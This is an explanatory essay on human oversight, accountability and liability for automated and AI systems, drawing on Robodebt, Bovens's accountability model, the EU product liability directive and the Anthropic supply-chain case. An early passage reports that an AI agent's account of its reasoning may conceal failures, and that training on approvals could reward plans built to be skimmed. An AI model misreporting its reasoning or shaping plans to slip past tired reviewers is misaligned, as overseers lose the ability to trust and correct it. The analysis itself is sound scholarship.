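If a manager spends 20 seconds approving each step of a 200-step task, she spends more than an hour on work she delegated to save time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the likely result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The manager also wants the task finished, so she is poorly suited to stopping it.

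Asking the agent for more explanation may not help, because its account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and may conceal failures. Testers also cannot list every sequence of steps beforehand, because people use agents for tasks whose steps nobody has specified.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the training could reward plans that are easy to skim, because tired users approve plans that are short and confident. This is a hypothesis from a position paper that reports no new experiment. They acknowledge the objection that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions.

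### What lawmakers can change

One response is to exercise control before the system acts. Securities rules require limits that automatically block an order, and under the Geneva texts an officer's settings count as a form of control. But early settings can be wrong. The Patriot's automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, as well as safe corridors for returning aircraft, which protect pilots even if an operator is inattentive.

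Limiting where and for how long a system runs makes its surroundings more predictable. Such limits work best if the machine enforces them, which McGee's Tesla did not do.

Data protection regulators, the AI Act and California's rules require a reviewer with competence and authority. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study worked in the relevant professions, and more than half often used decision software, but they still made errors, so competence alone evidently doesn't prevent them. TechDispatch (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions". It recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions.

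The AI Act makes this harder by dividing the work between providers and deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the two have unequal duties in dealing with automation bias. The provider must enable people to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases those people handle in an hour. None of these civilian rules caps that number, although the US drone rules set a similar limit by normally allowing a pilot to fly only one drone at a time.

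Lawmakers can also stop requiring human oversight. Britain has done so for many automated decisions, as long as people can contest them, and plans to let the user of a self-driving car stop watching the road. This could reduce errors where software does better alone than with a reviewer. But doing so too readily is risky, since accusations by Michigan's unemployment agency were wrong far more often without a human reviewer than with one.

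### Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies make it easier to justify a flawed algorithm because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning it.

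Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

American governments have mostly kept the approach he criticised. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in public-sector AI policy, from a White House framework to state legislation.

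People who want to redesign the reviewer's job accept much of Green's evidence but think it mainly describes badly designed jobs. Mitchell and colleagues propose having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's, rotating them between tasks, and keeping people who benefit from an approval away from the decision. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest monitoring overrides for bias and telling reviewers how their decisions turned out. No trial has yet shown how much either full set of measures would improve decisions.

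Tests could supply that evidence, and the article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require them. An employer could plant known errors among a reviewer's cases and count how many she catches. The test would need many planted errors, because if she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. Staff may also learn to look for planted errors rather than real ones.

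Green could welcome the tests, because his first stage already requires evidence that oversight works. It is harder to say what an agency should do if its reviewers fail and it can't afford a better design. On Green's view, the agency should not use the reviewers' presence to justify the algorithm. But the old process may have been worse, and an agency that abandons the software also needs evidence about the people who will decide without it.

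His proposal covers only governments. Cigna did not need public approval to adopt PXDX, so any test of its doctors would have to come from an insurance regulator or a court.

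## Accountability: who answers, to whom, and with what consequence

An insurance regulator or court that examined how Cigna's doctors review claims would be holding the company to account. The best-known model of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. In his model, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

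The forum may be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court. It may approve of what the actor did, and someone else may impose the consequences. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot order anything, but parliament can put pressure on a minister who ignores them. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible; if they aren't, an official who answers questions is just providing information.

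Bovens treats accountability as one form of control. A minister can also control her officials by giving them orders, without asking them to justify anything. Accountability mostly works after the event, although people who expect to have to explain themselves may act more carefully beforehand.

People also use the word for openness, fault-finding or paying for damage. Suppose a city uses cameras and software to fine drivers in bus lanes. Each of these can then occur without the others:

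- **Transparency:** The city publishes the software's code and error rate, but nobody has the job of examining them or the power to act on them.
- **Blame:** Local people blame a programmer who has left the company. Nobody can make her explain herself, and she owes nothing.
- **Liability:** The city compensates a driver under a rule that applies regardless of fault, and nobody asks how the mistake happened.
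- **Accountability:** Auditors who could have recommended her dismissal question the head of transport in private. They conclude that she did her job well.

### Organisations and named people

It is often hard to say who the actor should be, because many people contribute to a decision. Bovens describes four ways of dealing with this "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or start with its highest official, who answers for everyone below. It can also pick any member to answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets, or judge each person on their own contribution. He considers individual judgement the fairest, but outsiders often can't find out who did what.

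| Field | Who answers | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | The controller, usually an organisation | Data protection authority | Order to stop; fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK finance | The firm and a named senior manager | Financial regulators | Fine; ban from the industry |
| EU aviation | The airline, with an accountable manager | Aviation authority | Suspension or loss of the airline's certificate |
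| Canadian government | A senior official in the department | Head of the department; Treasury Board | Corrective measures; discipline |
| Armed conflict | Soldiers and commanders | Superiors; criminal courts | Discipline; prison |
| Armed conflict | The state | Other states; international courts | Duty to make reparation |

The GDPR mainly holds the organisation accountable. A controller must be able to demonstrate compliance, so a lack of records can put it in breach even if nobody has suffered harm. Because of the same duty, a controller sued over a data leak has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023.

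An organisation cannot pass this duty to its software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which the tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

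Reed and colleagues also point out that an organisation that monitors closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plead ignorance. The duty to demonstrate compliance weakens that plea, since a controller without records cannot show that it complied. But regulators tend to be lenient with organisations that followed official guidance, so good records may protect a company whose system treated people badly.

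In British financial regulation, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, requires firms to allocate responsibilities to individual senior managers. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for the relevant area, but it must prove that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

A 2023 case suggests what reasonable steps involve when a supplier runs the technology. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform run by a sister company, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that the sister company was ready. He was accountable for how the bank supervised its supplier, even though he did not run the platform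 himself.

The government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) and the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) contain a first set of changes, most of which took effect in April 2026. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government says it intends to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval, though these managers would have the same duties as the rest. The government also intends to repeal the detailed statutory rules on "statements of responsibilities", the documents that list what each manager answers for, and let the regulators set their own. Those documents probably matter more than prior approval, because without them a regulator would first have to work out whom to question. These further changes require legislation, and HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026)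 reports that the government has included them in a wider financial services package.

EU aviation law requires an airline to appoint an accountable manager, usually the chief executive, who has the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. If the finance department refuses a safety director's request for more mechanics, the accountable manager can't use that refusal as an excuse, because the manager has authority over funding.

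The AI Act has no equivalent of the accountable manager, so the people who oversee a high-risk system may depend on a budget that someone else controls. If a bank had to name such a manager for its credit software, that person could hire more reviewers and would have to explain any shortage to the regulator.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, makes an assistant deputy minister responsible for each federal programme's system. Before the system is used, this official must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest. The department must also explain its decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

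The forum is the weak part of the Canadian arrangement. The department fills in its own questionnaire, and the Treasury Board, which can impose consequences, is a committee of ministers from the same government. People can ask a court to review a decision, but they may not win just by showing that an official failed to follow the directive, because it is a government policy, not a statute.

### Robodebt

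Robodebt was an Australian scheme that accused welfare recipients of having been overpaid. Between 2015 and 2019, its software compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not provide payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, and then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging that total over the year gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she had truthfully reported none. The software calculated a debt that she did not owe.

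Several forums had a chance to stop the scheme early. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme in 2017, but a senior official misled the investigators.

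The Robodebt scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which counts more than 500,000 victims. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* puts the number at 433,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised but did not admit legal liability. At that point the government had agreed to pay, but nobody had publicly explained how the scheme came about.

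The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry that could compel people to testify, took up that question in 2022. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records that it heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents. It still found so little direct evidence of what had happened that it relied heavily on emails and briefs. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the commission concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its finding that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm.

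The royal commission also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined to investigate them. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC said the royal commission had already explored their conduct and the NACC could not impose sanctions itself. On Bovens's model, a forum's inability to punish is a poor reason to refuse a case, because others can act on its findings.

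The NACC then had to answer for its own decision. Its inspector investigated after receiving hundreds of complaints, and found that the NACC's commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from the decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first*. The NACC agreed to let an independent person reconsider the matter.

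On 11 March 2026, the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC 2026). According to a statement by Kate Chaney MP, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017, and the other intentionally misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges (Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026)).

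Both findings are about deceiving other officials, which is easy to trace to one person. It is much harder to assign individual responsibility for an unlawful scheme that ministers, lawyers and programmers built together over several years.

The royal commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports.

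### Armed forces

In armed forces, the people who give orders usually also act as the forum. Superiors can investigate and discipline a soldier, and a military, national or international court can try the soldier for a war crime.

In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières called for an independent international investigation. The US military conducted its own investigation and disciplined 16 of its members, but nobody faced criminal charges. The 16 were accountable in Bovens's sense, but the forum they answered to was part of the same military that had carried out the attack.

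The principle that accountability cannot pass to machines dates from the Geneva talks of 2019. In the December 2025 draft by CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the principle covers the decisions of states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and applies throughout a weapon's life cycle. The report that states adopted in September 2026 also contains measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

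The principle fits Bovens's model, since a weapon can't justify what it did and loses nothing if a court condemns it. But whether a particular commander faces a forum depends on the commander's own state or a court with jurisdiction. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability also requires meaningful human control. That is plausible for an operator on trial, but a state has to answer for its armed forces even without such control.

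### Information that someone else holds

An actor can only give an account of what it knows. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that this is a serious problem for AI, because several companies usually produce a system together and none controls the whole.

Suppose a contractor sells a welfare office software for assessing claims. The contractor built it on a developer's language model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The office knows the claimants and the law but not how the developer trained the model. The developer may not know that welfare offices use it. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each participant can see its "accountability horizon". Most can see the companies they deal with directly, and perhaps one step further.

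A fault introduced by one organisation can affect decisions made by another. If an update by the developer causes the model to misread handwritten payslips, the office may notice a rise in refusals without knowing about the update.

The law still tends to hold the office to account. Under the GDPR, the office is likely to be the controller, while its suppliers describe themselves as processors, who act on the controller's instructions and have fewer duties. But a local office can't tell a large cloud company how to run its service. It gets a standard contract, which the company can often change at will. The Court of Justice decides who is a controller or processor from the facts rather than the contract's labels, but only after someone has brought a case.

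Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users don't learn of risks: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers haven't noticed the risk themselves, or the risk arises only when several components work together. Disclosure rules address confidentiality, but suppliers can't disclose a risk that nobody knows about. Reed and colleagues would leave the user primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft, a large supplier, funded the research.

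To do this, regulators would need to know who the suppliers are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between these organisations.

### Logs, contracts and audits

One remedy is to keep better records. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, under which an organisation records relevant information at every stage, starting with the problem it wanted the algorithm to solve. The welfare office would record its reasons for buying the software as well as the score for each claim.

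But each company's records usually cover only its own part of the chain. Record-keeping can also change the work, an effect that *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines. For instance, caseworkers may stop overriding the software if they know that managers count the overrides.

Engineers could also settle who oversees what before they build a system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents a table for documenting this. Experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven qualities, but most participants were students and the method has not been tried in a real industrial project.

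Contracts can oblige suppliers to share what they know. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act because a customer who put a system to a new use could have become responsible for training they couldn't inspect. The final Act partly addresses this by generally requiring the original provider to cooperate in such cases. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access, and developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them. Reed and colleagues object that this documentation is generic, since a developer can't predict how the risks at a bank in Frankfurt will differ from those at one in London.

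An audit lets an outsider test the system, but the result may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. The auditor also needs access to every company whose part in the system matters, but the office can grant access only to its own part.

### A refusal that nobody can explain

Suppose a welfare office keeps excellent records and refuses a man's application for a disability benefit. The log shows when his documents arrived, which version of the software read them, and that the software gave his claim 41 of the 50 points he needed. It also shows that an official had the file open for six minutes and confirmed the refusal. When the man asks why he got 41 points, neither the office nor the contractor knows.

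Of Bovens's elements of accountability, only the justification is missing. The office has a duty to answer, and a tribunal can question it, judge its conduct and overturn the refusal. But the man wants to know what entitled the office to refuse him, and the log shows only how the refusal came about.

An official could answer that without understanding the model, by comparing the file with the legal conditions for the benefit. She might find that the man had worked full-time throughout the period. The tribunal should be wary of a reason the office found only after he complained, but it could at least check whether the reason was true. If nobody at the office can find a legal reason for the refusal, it is unjustified and the tribunal should overturn it.

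EU data protection law would give a similar result if the refusal counted as an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a controller must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, so the office couldn't meet this duty by sending the man the log and the code.

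In Robodebt, by contrast, officials could explain exactly how averaging produced a debt, but the law did not allow them to calculate debts that way.

An Australian tool for assessing older people who need care at home comes closer to the example. Assessors enter information about a person, and an algorithm recommends a level of support that the assessors can't change, even if they consider it clinically wrong. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the federal ombudsman found no meaningful public explanation of how the algorithm reached its results. He wants the law to let assessors correct the algorithm's errors.

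Overturning one refusal also helps only one claimant. The welfare office could lose one appeal after another and keep using the software, as happened with Robodebt. A data protection authority could order the office to stop using it, and a parliamentary committee could ask who approved the purchase. The official who approved it could have insisted on software that ties each refusal to a legal condition, whereas the official who confirmed the refusal had only a score to go on and six minutes to decide.

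## Liability: where control matters and where it does not

A tribunal that overturns a wrongful refusal gives the man his benefit, but it may not compensate him for the months he lived without it. Compensation depends on the law of liability, which offers victims several kinds of claim. Control plays a different role in each, and in some it hardly matters.

Suppose one of the forty delivery robots rolls off a kerb at dusk. A cyclist swerves, falls and injures her spine. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to €900,000. The delivery company bought the robot from a manufacturer that can still update its software. A maintenance firm fitted the robot's camera at a slight angle. The supervisor is watching four other robots at the time.

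### Negligence

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) summarises California's version, under which people are responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property or person. In negligence, control is evidence of what a careful person could have done. The supervisor had a stop button but couldn't see the robot, so a careful person in her position would probably have done no better. Her managers decided how many robots she watched, and they could have hired a second supervisor or bought an alarm, so her lack of control is evidence against them.

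In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as an inequality. Omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the fleet has one accident every five years, with an average loss of €100,000, and an alarm would prevent three-quarters of these accidents. The alarm would save 0.2 × 0.75 × €100,000, or €15,000 a year. If it costs €10,000 a year, the company is careless not to buy it. If it costs €20,000 a year, the company could have prevented the accident but didn't have to, and the cyclist needs other evidence of carelessness. Judges seldom have such figures, and English courts weigh the same factors without a formula.

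More than one party can be at fault for the same accident, as the driver and the carmaker were in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### Employers and their machines

If the supervisor had been watching football instead of her screen, the company would have to pay for her carelessness even if its managers had made no mistake. This is vicarious liability, and it depends on the company's right to direct her work, whether or not she obeys. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after one of its drivers blocked a rival's bus, although the company had forbidden this in writing. The employer also doesn't need to know how to do the job. The UK Supreme Court observed in 2012 that employers can now tell employees what to do, but often not how to do it. For example, a hospital manager can assign a surgeon to an operation without being able to direct how the surgeon performs it.

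A company can direct a robot more completely than it can direct an employee, but vicarious liability requires a wrong by the worker, and a robot can't commit one. A victim could therefore be worse off if a robot injures her than if a careless human courier does. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that a company that uses an autonomous machine as it would use a human helper should be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. Under this proposal, a court would hold the robot to the standard people expect of a human courier until machines outperform people at the task. After that, it would compare the robot with similar machines that the company could have been expected to use.

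### Keepers and operators

Under strict liability, a person can be liable even if nobody was careless. German law applies this rule to the keeper of a vehicle. Control here means power over a source of danger.

The same expert group extended this idea to new technology. It defined an "operator" as the person who controls the risk connected with a technology's operation and benefits from that operation. The group wanted operators to be strictly liable when they use technology in public places that could typically cause significant harm. It used "control" broadly enough to include merely switching the technology on, and acknowledged that operators have less say over the details as systems become more autonomous.

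A robot fleet can have two operators in this sense. The delivery company is the "frontend operator", because it decides where and when the robots run and earns the fees. If the manufacturer continuously defines the robots' features and provides essential support, it is the "backend operator". The group would have held the operator with more control strictly liable. The cyclist would then have to work out whether choosing the streets gives more control over the risk than choosing how a robot recognises a kerb.

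The European Parliament avoided this difficulty in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose a regulation. Under its draft, both operators of a high-risk AI system would have been liable to the victim for the whole loss, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. The operators would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had over the risk, but the victim would not have needed to work out those shares. Existing product liability law would have taken precedence for a backend operator that was also the manufacturer.

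The Commission did not adopt this plan. In 2022 it proposed a new product liability directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would still have required fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission dropped this proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and according to Bauer it has no successor. The cyclist's negligence claim against the delivery company therefore depends on national rules of evidence.

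All these proposals assume the victim can find an operator. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines software that sells a service, pays for its own servers and keeps running after every record of its owner has disappeared. He suggests giving ownership to whoever first gains access to such software and takes custody of it, with a bounty if the software isn't worth having. If strict liability came with ownership, the bounty would have to exceed the damages the new owner could expect to pay.

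### Personal fault in criminal law

Criminal law is the area of law least likely to hold one person liable for what another person or a machine has done. Serious offences generally require personal fault, though some minor offences, such as speeding in Britain, do not.

A complete loss of control can be a defence. English judges often use the example of a driver attacked by a swarm of bees. She is not guilty of dangerous driving, because for those few seconds she isn't really driving. A driver who falls asleep has lost just as much control, but she is guilty if she carried on driving when she knew she was tired. The court looks for the last point at which the driver had both control and a reason to act differently.

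In the robot's case, that point may come months before the accident. Suppose an engineer at the delivery company knew that the cameras missed dark kerbs and approved evening deliveries anyway. If the cyclist had died, a prosecutor would have a stronger case against the engineer than against the supervisor, even though only the supervisor had a button to stop the robot that evening. In Britain, the company could also be guilty of corporate manslaughter if its senior managers had been grossly careless in organising the work.

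Prosecutors have charged people who were supposed to be watching the road. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

### Defective products

The cyclist's best claim is probably against the manufacturer. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. "Product" now expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the law's publication, cites a recital under which developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

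Under the Directive, people can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Companies can't claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for property used exclusively for work. If the robot had dented a plumber's van that he used only for his business, he would have to sue under another law. The nurse in Cologne could not use the Directive to claim for her refused loan, because it doesn't cover harm from a wrong credit score.

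A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must take all circumstances into account, including the product's foreseeable use, the other products it is likely to work with and any ability to keep learning after the sale. A delivery robot that can't detect a kerb at dusk is probably defective, because evening deliveries are a foreseeable use.

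If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the cyclist can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue the "fulfilment service provider", a company that handles at least two of the storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch of the product. If no EU-based company further up the supply chain can be identified, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor can become liable if it does neither within a month. These companies are liable because the cyclist can reach them, whether or not they had any influence on the design.

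The new rules apply to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", the date also given in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Because the old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, neither law would have covered a product first marketed on that day. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this. A robot of the same model that was first marketed in November 2026 remains under the old law of 1985.

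Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A claimant needs to check whether her country has done so, because she would sue under the national act. If the country is late, she generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

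### Proving the defect

The cyclist must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Most of the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers, so the Directive helps her in two stages.

She first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a video of the robot and a medical report. At her request, the court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, for example if it is a month of raw sensor data.

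The court then presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The cyclist shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use.

Once the court has established a defect, it also presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect. Separately, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the system is technically complex. The cyclist must still show that what she has to prove is likely, perhaps with evidence that other robots of this model have rolled off kerbs at dusk. The manufacturer can try to rebut all these presumptions.

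### Control after the sale

Under the Directive's definition of "manufacturer's control", a manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies parts of the product, including software updates, or authorises someone else to do so. Merely having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades" is also enough, so Smith's distinction between controlling something and being able to control it makes no difference here.

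Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect is due to software, a connected digital service or a substantial modification within their control. They also lose it if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe.

Suppose the delivery company bought the robot in February 2027, when its cameras recognised dark kerbs reliably. A 2028 update makes the robot miss some kerbs, and the accident happens in 2029. The manufacturer is liable even though the robot was safe when it was sold. If instead new street lighting confuses the cameras and the manufacturer sends no update, it may be liable for failing to send one. If the delivery company installs other navigation software without the manufacturer's consent, the change is outside the manufacturer's control. The delivery company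 may then count as a manufacturer itself if the modification is substantial and the company puts the robot back into service.

Continuing control also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was sold or while it was within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer still controls a robot sold in 2027, a discovery made in 2028 can therefore count against the manufacturer. Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may introduce new ones for particular types of product. Other defences include that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

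Some limits protect manufacturers that keep improving their products. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. Claims also expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Only a substantial modification restarts the period. A manufacturer that still sends routine updates to a twelve-year-old robot therefore has control over it but usually no liability under the Directive.

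A manufacturer would probably be making a mistake if it gave up the ability to send updates to reduce its liability. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective, and a connected robot that nobody can repair could be defective from the day it is sold.

### The same power as a security risk

In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit attached a different consequence to a supplier's continuing influence over its software when it ruled against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports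 that in March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 procurement law. The department then ordered its removal.

The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Miller and Swift (2026) report that Anthropic told the court it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no "kill switch". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version. The federal appeals court in Washington still upheld the supply chain risk designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", so each new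 version gives Anthropic another opportunity to shape what Claude will refuse to do.

The majority held that the definition depends on what the company does and does not require a bad motive. It had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to an Associated Press report in myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" follows words like "sabotage" in the statute, she concluded that it covers deceptive acts and not the open enforcement of restrictions in a contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer object that, on the majority's reasoning, a cloud company that says it will cut off customers who don't pay might also be a supply chain risk.

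Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had struck down a parallel designation on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her reading of the law before her, which defines the risk more narrowly than the law in the appeal. But Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, while the appeals court saw only a failed contract negotiation.

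On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

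Under both the EU Directive and the American ruling, a supplier's ability to change its product can have consequences even if the supplier never uses it. Under the Directive, the supplier can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, but only if someone suffers damage. Under the ruling, the supplier can lose a customer before anything has gone wrong, and nobody owes compensation. The Directive also gives suppliers a reason to send safety updates, whereas the ruling gives the Pentagon a reason to avoid suppliers that might change their products in ways it dislikes. Freezing the software would satisfy neither, since the Pentagon wants new versions and a European court may treat a missing update as the defect.

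### When programs make contracts

Contract law mainly concerns what the parties agreed and knew, so control can matter even less than it does in product liability, as in a Singapore case about two trading programs.

B2C2, a trading firm, used software to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. The software's programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, in case the software could not get enough market data. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side caused other customers' accounts to buy ether from B2C2 at about that price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

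B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at the programmer's knowledge, because a program of this kind does only what its programmer set it to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the test, which is whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to exploit the mistake. The relevant period runs from the programming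 to the formation of the contract.

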